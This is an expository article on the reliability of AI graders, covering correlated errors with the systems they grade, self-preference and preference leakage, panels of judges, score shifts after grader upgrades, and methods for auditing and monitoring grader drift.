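Suppose the research assistant answers 100 questions and gets 20 wrong, so its true accuracy is 80%. Two AI graders each pass all 80 right answers. The first has no particular tendency to make the assistant's mistakes and passes 2 of the 20 wrong answers, which gives a score of 82%. The second was trained on much the same text as the assistant and passes 12 of the wrong answers, which gives a score of 92%.

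The team might add a second grader and count an answer as right only if both accept it. If the two graders were independent and each missed a tenth of the wrong answers, both would miss about one in a hundred, and the score would fall to 80.2%. But if the second grader misses the same errors as the first, it accepts the same 12 wrong answers and the score stays at 92%. The two graders then agree on every answer, which makes the score look better supported than it is.

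Shared errors can hide progress too. If developers fix the 12 mistakes that the grader accepts, the true score rises from 80% to 92% while the reported score stays at 92%. But they are more likely to fix the 8 that the grader catches, which raises the reported score to 100% with 12 answers still wrong. Having humans grade a random sample of the answers would reveal this, if they don't make the same mistakes.

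### Models that choose the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard of 71 models, each multiple-choice question has three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong options at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard of 349 models, where most questions have ten options, they picked the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected by chance.

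Models from the same company or with the same base architecture agreed more often on wrong answers. More accurate models did too, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

Random choice is a weak baseline, because people who write tests try to make the wrong options tempting. Wrong answer keys also exaggerate the overlap. If the key is wrong and two models both give the right answer, they count as sharing an error. Wrong keys account for a larger share of accurate models' apparent mistakes, so they may explain part of the rise in overlap with accuracy. They probably can't explain most of the overlap on Hugging Face, because Land and Bikel flagged only about 5% of the questions they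 analysed, and many models get far more than 5% of questions wrong.

Kim and colleagues then used the most accurate model from each company as a grader, which marked an answer right if it matched its own. The reported accuracy in that set-up is

reported accuracy = share both get right + r × share both get wrong

where r is how often the two agree when both are wrong. Take a grader that is right on 90% of questions and a system that is right on 70%, and suppose the system fails every question that the grader fails. They are both right on 70% and both wrong on 10%. If r is 0.6, the grader reports 76%. For a stronger system that is right on 95%, and whose few mistakes the grader also makes, it reports 90% + 0.6 × 5%, or 93%. A true gap of 25 points shrinks to 17.

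The study found that each grader overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated more accurate ones. The underrating is another example of Soboroff's ceiling, and it partly results from the set-up, since the grader never read an argument that might have changed its answer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a setup closer to ordinary grading. They gave 39 models 8,707 hard questions, both as multiple choice and as questions to answer in their own words. From the multiple-choice answers, they measured each model's accuracy and how closely its mistakes resembled each grader's. Nine AI graders then marked the written answers right or wrong without an answer key. The similarity measure works like kappa, with chance agreement set at the level two models with those accuracies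 would reach if their errors were unrelated. It counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

All nine graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, depending on the grader. For example, Qwen2.5 72B gave Qwen2.5 7B 71% and Llama 3.1 70B 67%, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5 7B only 41%.

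This is fairly direct evidence that graders miss what similar systems miss, though only for questions with one right answer. The evidence is also correlational, because nobody knows how to make a model's errors less like a grader's without changing its abilities. In a separate comparison of 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. All these models are now old, so the exact figures may not hold for current ones.

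### Graders that agree with each other more than with people

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied five newer graders on work that people had already graded. Two, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are decision models, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. The other three, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, are fast, cheap language models. All five applied the same written criteria to nine sets of items.

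Seven of the sets used rating scales. The table gives the average weighted kappa, which penalises a near miss less than a large one, for Jev and the three language models:

| Work graded | AI graders with each other | AI graders with human labels | One rater with the other raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essays by English learners | 0.38 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| Single turns in a dialogue | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
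| Whole dialogues | 0.61 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Replies from an AI assistant | 0.66 | 0.31 | not available |
| Long answers to questions | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| Replies in topical chat | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Replies in personal chat | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

On all seven sets, the AI graders agreed with each other more than with the human labels.

Rao and Callison-Burch also took Jev's 12 most confident wrong verdicts in each set, 84 in total, and looked up the three language models' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated Jev's mistake, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. That baseline comes from how often each language model gave the same wrong verdict on other items with the same criterion and human label, so it already allows for graders that are all strict or all lenient. For the Decider's most confident errors, 86.5% of the language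 models' verdicts repeated the mistake, compared with an expected 47.9%. Some overlap there is unsurprising, because the Decider's training code uses a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna to label examples.

### Are the human labels to blame?

In this study, an error is a disagreement with the human labels, but people also disagree with each other. On four of the six sets with several raters, the AI graders matched the human labels better than one rater matched the others. If the labels are noisy, several accurate graders will agree with each other more than with the labels, and some of the "errors" they share will be correct judgments.

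Noise could explain much of the 96%. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on sets with several raters, 62 were on items the raters disagreed on. The other ten were on items where the raters were unanimous, so they are harder to attribute to noise, but ten items are too few to support a firm conclusion.

Labels can also measure the wrong thing. For the long answers, a rule that checked only whether ChatGPT or a Reddit user had written the answer matched 68.1% of the labels. No AI grader did significantly better.

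Human raters' habits may explain some of the remaining shared errors. In the learner essays, people gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of cases, while neither Jev nor any of the language models did so in more than 4.2%. The raters had their own instructions and may have followed conventions that were missing from the criteria the AI graders read. Shared errors of that kind can be fixed simply by writing the conventions down or including graded examples. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and it doesn't fit the Decider, which matched the essay labels about as often as a single rater did.

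So the 96% probably overstates how often several AI graders are wrong together. A project can check how many of its own AI graders' apparent shared errors are real by having experts judge the items where the graders agree with each other but not with the raters.

### Graders that favour their own work

A grader may also give higher scores to a particular style, especially its own. If a strong model picks its own answer over another model's, it may be biased, or its answer may be better.

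Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to separate the two for 20 models. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of 10, and answers within a quarter of a point of each other counted as equally good. Each of the 20 models then chose between its own answer and an equally good one, with the pair shown in both orders. The researchers counted how often each model picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it consistently picked a designated answer when neither was its own.

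Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias. Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer 74% of the time, compared with 43% for the designated answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose its own answer 19% of the time, compared with 42% for the designated answer. Among the 13 models that could reliably recognise a much better answer, six clearly favoured themselves, four clearly favoured others, and three did neither. A team therefore can't assume that a capable grader judges its own answers fairly, or that any bias will be in its own favour.

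The study's main weakness is that it relied on AI graders to decide which answers were equally good. Human experts agreed with those decisions on 79.8% of a deliberately difficult sample. But if GPT-5 and Gemini both overrate Claude's style, for instance, Claude would be right to choose the other answer, and the study would record Claude as biased against its own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which also used AI verdicts as its reference, found that response style and the data used in a model's later training both influence self-preference.

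### Graders that favour their students

Developers often train a new model on answers written by an existing "teacher" model. The new model can pick up the teacher's style, and a grader related to the teacher may then overrate the new model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer the same 30,000 prompts. The researchers trained a separate copy of a small model on each set of answers, then had the three teachers grade the copies against each other.

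Their score measures how far a teacher's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two teachers' rates. If GPT-4o gives its student a 60% win rate and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50% and GPT-4o is 20% above it. The final score averages this excess over the two teachers. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, it fell as the grader became less closely related to the teacher:

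| Grader's relation to the model that wrote the training data | Preference leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The data-writing model had itself learned from the grader | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company and series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The graders couldn't reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the teachers had left a detectable trace. In a later test, Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style. This reduced the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, so style seems to account for about half of the effect in that pair.

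The score between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, which may mean that neither favoured its student. But the score compares the two graders with each other, so it would also be zero if both had the same bias and overrated the same student.

This complicates grading an outside company's assistant, because companies rarely disclose which models generated their training data. A grader that was independent of last year's assistant may have been used to train this year's.

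### When developers build the grader into the system

Circularity is most obvious when a system uses the grader directly. Clarke and Dietz had warned of this in search, and Dietz and colleagues measured the effect in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They reordered the results of each of the top 60 systems from TREC's 2024 track by the grades of UMBRELA, the track's AI grader. They then scored the new lists using NDCG, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with human labels. NDCG is higher when the most relevant documents come first, and a perfect score is 1.

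Twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, which would leave almost no room for improvement. The same systems scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels.

The rankings also became less reliable. UMBRELA and people disagreed on the order of about 8% of pairs of systems before the reordering and 18% after it. Among the top 20 systems, the rank correlation after the reordering was 0.44, only slightly below the 0.51 that Clarke and Dietz found before it. Reordering every system with the same grades probably also made the systems more alike, and so harder to rank. The inflated scores are therefore clearer evidence of circularity than the changed order.

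The reordering improved the results as judged by human labels, so an honest developer can make a real improvement and still report a meaningless score. The experiment is an extreme case because it used the same stored grades to order the results and to score them, but Dietz and colleagues point out that the same circularity can arise by accident through training data or shared design choices.

### Graders from other companies

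Dietz and colleagues suggest reserving one family of models for grading and keeping it out of every system under test. They also suggest that a panel of voting models exclude any that shares a lineage with the system being graded. These are sensible defences against self-preference and preference leakage, but they don't remove mistakes that models from different companies share. Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues, and Rao and Callison-Burch all found such mistakes.

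Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, found that four small open models from Meta, Google, Mistral and Alibaba tended to err in the same direction. When judging whether passages were relevant to a search, the models rated 19% to 45% of passages higher than human raters did, and only 2% to 11% lower. They were almost as confident in their wrong verdicts as in their right ones. A project can correct for this generosity once it has human labels. But getting a similar score after switching from one of these graders to another is weak evidence that the score is right.

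### Panels of graders

A panel can correct its members' mistakes only if they make different ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine AI graders from seven model families on items that 100 people had labeled, which greatly reduces the noise in the reference labels. In the main task, the graders decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Kohli converted their overlap into a number of independent votes:

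effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of graders and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine graders and a φ of 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. Adding more graders of the same kind could never raise it above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6.

On the main task, the panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. If the graders' errors had been independent, a panel with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%. Kohli found that the difficulty of the items, measured by how much people disagreed about them, explained only 7% to 14% of that shortfall. On two related tasks, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points.

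People share errors too. The corresponding number of effective votes was 4.0 to 5.8 for people, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the AI graders. This comparison favors people because their majority vote was the reference label, so any mistake most of them shared counted as correct. Some of the AI graders' overlap may also come from a labeling convention, since about half of the wrong verdicts on items that all nine got wrong were "contradiction". Clearer instructions might fix some of those errors.

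Larger panels don't seem to help much. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 graders were equivalent to about two independent votes on the same three tasks. The panel reproduced the split in human opinion on each item about as well as two to four randomly chosen human labels did. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on judging whether answers were correct, and found that the best three-member jury was right 89.61% of the time, compared with 89.55% for the best single grader. When the graders debated, the result was never better than the strongest participant alone.

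Choosing a panel's members more carefully can make it slightly more accurate. In panels of five or seven, Li, Yu and Li replaced up to two of the most accurate graders, which tended to duplicate each other, with graders that individually ranked 15th or lower. This raised the panels' accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but finding the right replacements takes human labels.

A project can check whether its own AI graders make the same mistakes by testing them on reports that raters have failed. Suppose there are 40 such reports and each of two AI graders wrongly passes 10. If their errors were independent, both would pass the same report in 2.5 cases on average (10 × 10 / 40). If they both pass the same 8, the second grader adds little, whether because they share training or because the faults in those reports are hard to spot.

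### Stronger graders and more reasoning

A more accurate grader makes fewer mistakes that the system it grades can share. In Kim and colleagues' set-up, a grader that is wrong on 10% of questions can add at most 10 points to a system's score, and one that is wrong on 4% can add at most 4, even if the system makes every one of the grader's mistakes. This limits the harm when a strong model grades a weak one, but it helps less at the frontier, where no available grader is much better than the system it has to grade.

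Stronger graders can still be biased by the order in which they see answers. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested eight graders on pairs of answers, then reversed the order within each pair. The weakest grader changed its verdict on 32% of pairs, and the strongest graders changed theirs on 12% to 15%.

Rao and Callison-Burch tried both remedies on Jev's confident errors. The share of repeated errors was 94.8% when they replaced the three language models with more expensive ones from the same companies, and 97.2% when they asked the original three to reason harder. Neither is a real improvement on 96.0%. The test of stronger models was not very demanding, though, because two of the three replacements were older than the models they replaced and none was its company's best. The doubts about the human labels also apply here, because more reasoning will not make a grader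 repeat a wrong label.

Asking graders to explain their reasoning before choosing doesn't reliably reduce self-preference. When Yang, Hu and colleagues tried this with four strongly biased graders, the bias sometimes grew slightly. It fell by 31.5% on average when the graders instead compared the two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the majority of the five verdicts decided the result.

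Li, Sun and colleagues used human-labeled pairs to measure preference leakage, a grader's bias toward student models related to it. GPT-4 wrongly preferred a related student more often than it wrongly preferred the other model, by 17.8 points. The gap was 15.6 points when GPT-4 reasoned step by step, and 7.3 when the researchers adjusted its verdicts for a bias measured on a separate set of answers.

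## Does the standard change when the AI grader is replaced?

Replacing a grader with a stronger one, or with one from another company, may reduce shared errors, but it can also change the scores of work that hasn't changed. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, measured this on 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, which has a scale from 0 to 1,000. Twelve AI graders scored every essay three times with the same rubric. They included five pairs of older and newer models from the same company:

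| Change of grader | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five differences were larger than chance would explain. Average marks at a school that always used the latest Claude Sonnet for grading would have risen by 45 points and then fallen by 133, even if the students' writing had not changed.

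The newer grader wasn't always closer to the human marks. Nova 2 Lite averaged 23 points below them, compared with 148 for the model it replaced, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below, compared with 56 for Sonnet 4.5. The human marks are a rough reference, because they came from websites that correct practice essays and the data don't show who gave each one, but the differences between versions don't depend on those marks.

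A team that chose graders by their correlation with people could easily miss such a shift, because correlation doesn't measure severity. The 12 graders' average scores spanned 219 points, yet their correlations with the human marks all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. Before collecting the data, Sunkavalli predicted that a new version would change severity but not kappa. However, kappa clearly changed in four of the five pairs. Tracking kappa would therefore give a team some warning, but it wouldn't show whether the new grader was stricter or more lenient.

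*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared graders' accuracy on four sets of labeled items. Moving from the smallest to the second-smallest of four Qwen3 models clearly improved accuracy on two of the sets. No other step did, including those between successive releases from the company MiniMax. An upgrade may therefore not make the grader more accurate. Verdicts can also change even when accuracy stays the same. If the old grader is wrong about 10 reports in 100 and the new one is wrong about a different 10, they are equally accurate but disagree on 20 reports.

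### Three ways a grader can change

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) examines what changes when a new version of an AI grader replaces the old one. The study used 348 research proposals based on machine-learning papers submitted to conferences from 2022 to 2026, with soundness scores and confirmed flaws from human reviewers. Zhang and Yang preregistered the study, fixing the main hypotheses and analyses for each stage before collecting that stage's scores.

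The study covers three upgrades: Qwen 3.5 to 3.6, Gemma 3 to 4, and Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, so no company could alter them during the study. The proposals and the prompt also stayed the same.

Zhang and Yang describe a grader with a simple formula:

score = g(w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b)

Each z is the grader's assessment of the proposal on one criterion, such as soundness or novelty, and each w is the weight of that criterion. The offset b makes the grader stricter or more lenient overall, and g turns the total into a number on the scale.

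If only b changes, the origin of the scale shifts, so all scores move in the same direction and the proposals stay in the same order. If the weights change, the order can change too. For example, a grader that gives more weight to soundness will move careful but dull proposals above exciting but shaky ones. If g becomes nearly flat, the grader loses resolution and gives good and bad proposals almost the same score. Nobody can observe the weights directly, so Zhang and Yang infer the kind of change from the pattern of scores.

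The three upgrades turned out very differently. In this table, the average change is in standard deviations of the scores, and separation is how far apart the grader scored 12 sound proposals and 12 flawed ones:

| Upgrade | Average change | Share of the top 30% that changed | Separation, old to new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 37% | 1.88 to 3.17 |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 stricter (could be zero) | 39% | 1.00 to 3.92 |
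| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 59% | 0.73 to 0.24 |

The Qwen upgrade mostly shifted all scores by about the same amount. The Gemma upgrade changed the average score little because two opposite changes nearly cancelled out. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.80 standard deviations on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest, and more lenient by 0.43 on the third they had rated highest.

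Gemma 4 was also the best grader of the six, at least judged by its rank correlation with reviewers' soundness scores, which was 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other models. If a project switched to it, the new scores would be more valid but not comparable with the old ones.

Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a different justification for each proposal, and when it only had to list defects, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It failed at the last step, turning the assessment into a number. Rewording the rubric without changing its meaning restored some of the variation in scores, and the model did not have this problem when it scored code. A team that spot-checked only the written justifications would probably not have noticed the problem.

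Zhang and Yang later tested two pairs of commercial models on 48 of the proposals. Replacing GPT-5.4 with GPT-5.5 lowered the average score from 5.96 to 5.25, while replacing DeepSeek's smaller V4 model with its larger one raised it from 4.75 to 5.48. These results don't support some developers' expectation that newer graders will be stricter.

Newer models might score differently because they know more about the research. To test this, Zhang and Yang gave the older and newer versions of Qwen and Gemma the same list of facts about each proposal. This barely narrowed the gap between their scores, and a list of irrelevant facts had at least as much effect. But the first list covered only about 5% of the flaws reviewers found, so evidence chosen by experts might still narrow the gap.

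### Why adjusting the scores can't restore the order

If a new grader averages half a point higher than the old one, a team can subtract half a point. This repairs a shift of origin, but not a change of order. Suppose the old grader gives soundness and novelty equal weight, and the new one gives soundness three times the weight of novelty:

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | New score |
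|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 8 | 6.5 | 5.75 |

A and B both scored 6 under the old grader, so a formula that converts old scores to new ones could turn both into a 7 or both into a 5, but it can't give them different scores. A and C have also changed places, and any formula that gives higher new scores to higher old scores will keep C above A. The old scores don't contain the information needed to correct these errors, so somebody has to grade the proposals again.

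For their model of a grader, Zhang and Yang prove that if the proposals are varied enough, their order stays the same only when every weight is multiplied by the same positive number. Otherwise some pairs change places, and no conversion that preserves order can turn the old scores into the new ones.

Their data fit this well. For Qwen, a straight-line conversion fitted to 40 or more randomly chosen proposals typically removed at least three quarters of the average shift. But even when fitted to all 220 proposals in the main pool, it reduced the spread of the individual changes by less than 8%. For Gemma, even the average shift was hard to remove, and conversions fitted to 80 proposals left more than a third of it in 77% of attempts.

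Sunkavalli also found that averages are easier to correct than individual scores. Correcting each version of Claude Sonnet with 100 human-marked essays changed the false 133-point decline to a change of −0.1 points on average, and a single correction would usually land within 13 points. But across the 12 graders, adjusting for severity in this way reduced the typical error on an individual essay only from 191 points to 160. With a pass mark of 600, one of the strictest graders still passed or failed 26% of essays incorrectly after the adjustment.

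So a team can often correct for a new grader if it publishes only an average, but not if it uses the scores to pick the best proposals. Even a corrected average can be wrong if the quality of the work changes. After an upgrade like Gemma's, a correction estimated on weak reports would raise the new grader's scores to offset its strictness. Once most of the reports were strong, the correction would need to lower them instead. For pass-or-fail verdicts, the sensitivity–specificity formula avoids this problem once the team has estimated the new grader's error rates.

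### Separating a new version from ordinary noise

Some of the difference between an old grader's scores and a new one's would also appear if a team ran the old grader twice. Evaluators often try to prevent this by setting temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, to zero. Lau (2026), in *Same Input, Different Scores*, tested five widely used models and found that their scores still varied substantially at that setting. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that the variation ranged from 0.13% for one Claude model to 5–10% for another, and was much greater on close calls.

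Many verdicts can change between runs of the same grader even when the total score barely moves. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the chatbot test Arena-Hard, found that rerunning the same grader moved the total score by about a point but changed the outcome on 21.2% of the prompts. So if a team switches graders and a fifth of its verdicts change, the entire difference might be noise. The team can check by running the old grader twice and comparing how many verdicts change between those runs with how many changed after the switch.

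Zhang and Yang did this for every grader in their study. A second run of the same version changed 24% to 29% of the top 30% for the Qwen models, 11% to 24% for the Gemma models, and 38% for Mistral Small 3.1. The upgrades added about 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral beyond the noise of the two versions. Much of the 59% for Mistral therefore comes from the old grader's inconsistency. That figure is also fragile because most proposals had the same score under the new version, so the top 30% depended mainly on how the researchers broke ties. Another count in the same study implies about 34%. The 93% of identical scores is much better evidence that the upgrade went wrong.

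Replacing the grader with a model from a different family usually changes results more than rerunning the same grader does. In *MÖVE* (2026), a test of language models for the German public sector, scores varied two to four times as much between three graders as between ten runs of one grader. *Pinned and Still Unstable* looked at 15 pairs of systems in which one was expected to win. The expected winner came out ahead in every rerun of the main grader for 12 pairs, but under every grader for only 8. Zhang and Yang found that swaps between model families changed 40% to 77% of the top 30%. Averaging repeated runs won't remove these differences, because it reduces only the variation between runs of the same grader.

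### Checking a new grader before using it

Zhang and Yang propose a short audit for a team that is about to switch graders. The old and new graders each grade a few dozen anchors more than once, for about 200 calls in total. The anchors have to include some known to be good and some known to be flawed. The team then asks three questions in order.

1. Has the new grader stopped discriminating? This is likely if it gives more than half of the anchors the same score, or if the good and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 standard deviations apart. The team should then not use it.
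2. Has the order changed by more than noise? The team compares the rank correlation between the two versions with each version's correlation with itself on a second run. If the versions agree with each other less than either agrees with itself, the team should grade the old work again with the new grader, or keep the old one.
3. Has the origin shifted? If the versions disagree on more than 10% of decisions to accept or reject, the team should adjust the scores using the anchors.

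The order matters because adjusting the scores of a grader that has stopped discriminating would give the right average and no information.

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds after seeing much of their data, so the two pairs of commercial models were a fairer test. The audit recommended adjusting the scores for both pairs. They checked the recommendation for the GPT pair on 220 more proposals, and the adjustment reduced disagreement about which to accept from 33% to 19%.

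However, those tests applied only the first and third questions. The second would have required grading the old work again, because the two GPT versions agreed less with each other on the anchors (a rank correlation of 0.85) than each did with itself (0.89 and 0.92). The larger sample showed the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.66 between versions and 0.82 between two runs of the newer one. All three open-weight upgrades would also have required regrading. If nearly every upgrade changes the ranking by more than noise does, the audit will usually require grading the old work again.

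Regrading all past outputs with the new AI grader is cheap for many projects. The team that grades 100 research reports a quarter has 1,200 after three years, and if it has kept them, regrading them all at half a cent per verdict would cost $6. All the verdicts would then follow one standard, the new grader's, but the team can only check whether that standard matches its own with human labels.

The audit gives only rough estimates of how far scores have moved. Estimates from the anchors were 0.30 standard deviations for Gemma and 0.45 for the GPT pair, while the shifts on the main pool were 0.11 and 0.73. About 24 anchors were usually enough to reach the same diagnosis for a grader that worked properly, but a result close to a threshold needs a larger sample. The anchors should also come from the same kind of work as the project, since an audit on code would have missed Mistral's failure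 on proposals.

### Detecting a change that nobody announced

A team can run an audit before a switch only if it knows the switch is coming. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of whether compressing language models makes their output more biased, found an unannounced change. The researchers had Claude and Gemini label whether answers endorsed a stereotype, and a day later had both label 150 of the answers again. Gemini removed the "endorse" label from 24 of the 75 answers that had it and didn't add it to any others. Random noise would probably have moved some answers in each direction. Claude didn't remove the label from any answers and added it to seven.

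The likely cause was the program the researchers used to send prompts to Gemini. It had updated itself between the two rounds and begun adding about 520 tokens (a few hundred words) of its own text before each prompt. For one compressed model, Gemini's labels from before and after the drift made endorsement appear to fall by 7 points, while Claude's labels showed almost no change.

The researchers switched off automatic updates and made Claude their main grader. To compare samples from before and after the update, they had Gemini grade both sets on the same day. A grader can change even when a team keeps the same model, because the software around the model is also part of the grader.

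Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, designed a monitor to catch such changes as they happen, for companies whose products handle a steady stream of requests. A cheap AI grader scores every output, and a stronger one scores a sample of them. An alarm goes off if the scores fall, but it can't show on its own whether the product has become worse or the stronger grader has become stricter.

To tell these apart, Li adds an anchor set and a second alarm.

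1. Before monitoring starts, the team sets aside items with human labels, 200 in Li's main tests. Neither the items nor the labels ever change.
2. The stronger grader scores every anchor. The average gap between its scores and the human labels is the baseline. This gap needn't be zero, because a constant difference in severity does no harm here.
3. After every fifth output, the grader as it is on that day scores one anchor chosen at random, and the monitor records the gap.
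4. The monitor places an imaginary bet on each gap. Starting with a stake of 1, it bets that the grader has become stricter, and a separate stake bets that it has become more lenient. Each criterion in the rubric has its own pair of stakes.
5. If any stake grows past a set limit, the second alarm goes off.

Li first rescales the gaps so that they run from 0 to 1, with 0.5 for a perfect match. The bet on a stricter grader then multiplies its stake by

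1 + λ × (baseline − gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, which the monitor chooses from earlier gaps only. Suppose the baseline is 0.5, a stricter grader brings the gap down to 0.4, and λ is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the stake by 1.1, so the stake passes 100 after 49 anchors, or 245 outputs. Real gaps jump around, which makes detection slower.

If the grader hasn't changed, every bet is fair, so the stake doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, someone who starts with 1 and makes only fair bets has at most a 1 in 100 chance of reaching 100, however long they play. Five criteria and two directions give ten stakes, so an alarm threshold of 100 keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 10%. This bound holds even if the team checks the stakes after every anchor.

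The usual method has no such protection. It compares recent gaps with the baseline using an ordinary significance test at the 5% level, and repeats the test whenever a new result arrives. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so 20 independent tests would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. In Li's experiments, when nothing had changed, this method raised a false alarm in 75% of streams on one dataset and 67% on the other.

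If the anchor alarm goes off first, or within W outputs after the main alarm, the monitor attributes the alarm to the grader. If the main alarm goes off first and the anchor alarm doesn't follow within W outputs, the monitor attributes it to the system. This works because a worse system can't change the grader's scores on existing anchors. The waiting period W is necessary because a stricter grader also lowers the system's scores, so it can set off the main alarm first.

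Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 outputs, drawn from real assistant answers and summaries, and changed the grader after the first 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient. The other kept the model but gave it a stricter prompt.

| Test | Assistant answers | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| More lenient model detected | 60 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
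| Stricter prompt correctly blamed, W = 50 | 91 of 120 | 115 of 120 |
| Stricter prompt correctly blamed, W = 300 | 110 of 120 | 120 of 120 |
| Anchor alarm when nothing had changed | 2 of 60 | 2 of 60 |

The stricter prompt is the harder test of the blame rule, because a more lenient grader raises the product's scores and the alarm responds only to falls. In half of those 120 runs, the product had also become worse. The monitor still counts blaming the grader as correct in those cases, so a team that had fixed its grader would still need to check the product.

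The results depend heavily on having enough anchors. With 50 anchors and one grading after every 20 outputs, the monitor detected the more lenient model in only 7% of streams. Its main setting costs about 64% as much as having the stronger grader score everything, and the anchors account for less than a third of that.

Two assumptions may not hold in a project that lasts for years. The first is that the baseline is exact. It was exact in Li's simulation, which reused stored scores, but a live grader gives slightly different scores on each run. A baseline from one run will therefore be slightly off, and a monitor that accumulates evidence for long enough may report that error as a change. Scoring the anchors several times at the start would make this less likely. The second assumption is that the human labels remain a good guide to what the team wants. They won't if the team comes to expect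 more of a report than it did in the first year.

The monitor is too slow for the team that grades 100 reports a quarter. On assistant answers, it took a median of about 500 outputs to detect the more lenient model, and this team would need five quarters to grade that many. The team would do better to have the AI grader rescore the whole anchor set before each quarter's grading, and to compare each item's score with its first-quarter score. Sunkavalli found that doing this with 20 essays would detect four of the five version changes at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point change would need about 100 essays. Twelve quarterly checks at the 5% level would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm, so the team should set a stricter level, such as 0.4%.

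### Keeping the old grader

A team could avoid most of this by freezing the grader, which means keeping the same model, prompt and software for the whole project. This is the right choice for a comparison that takes a few weeks, but three things can go wrong over several years.

The company that provides the model may withdraw it. Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays but before it could score the English ones. Even when a company keeps a dated version available, it can change how it runs the model. A team can avoid both risks by storing an open-weight model and running it on its own machines, but the models it can run may be weaker than the best commercial ones.

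A grader may also become less reliable as the systems it grades improve. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, using graders that had received extra training for the job. Their main experiment used olympiad-style mathematics problems. They collected answers from four older or smaller models, which solved 17% to 26% of the problems, and from five newer or larger ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each test item paired a right answer with a wrong one from the same model. The grader was shown each pair in both orders and had to pick the right answer.

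The researchers trained nine graders on the weaker models' answers, using three base models and three training methods. All nine were less accurate on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. The loss seems to come mostly from the mismatch between the answers a grader learned from and the ones it has to grade, rather than from strong models' wrong answers being harder to spot. When they trained the graders on the stronger models' answers instead, eight of the nine were more accurate on those than on the weaker models' answers.

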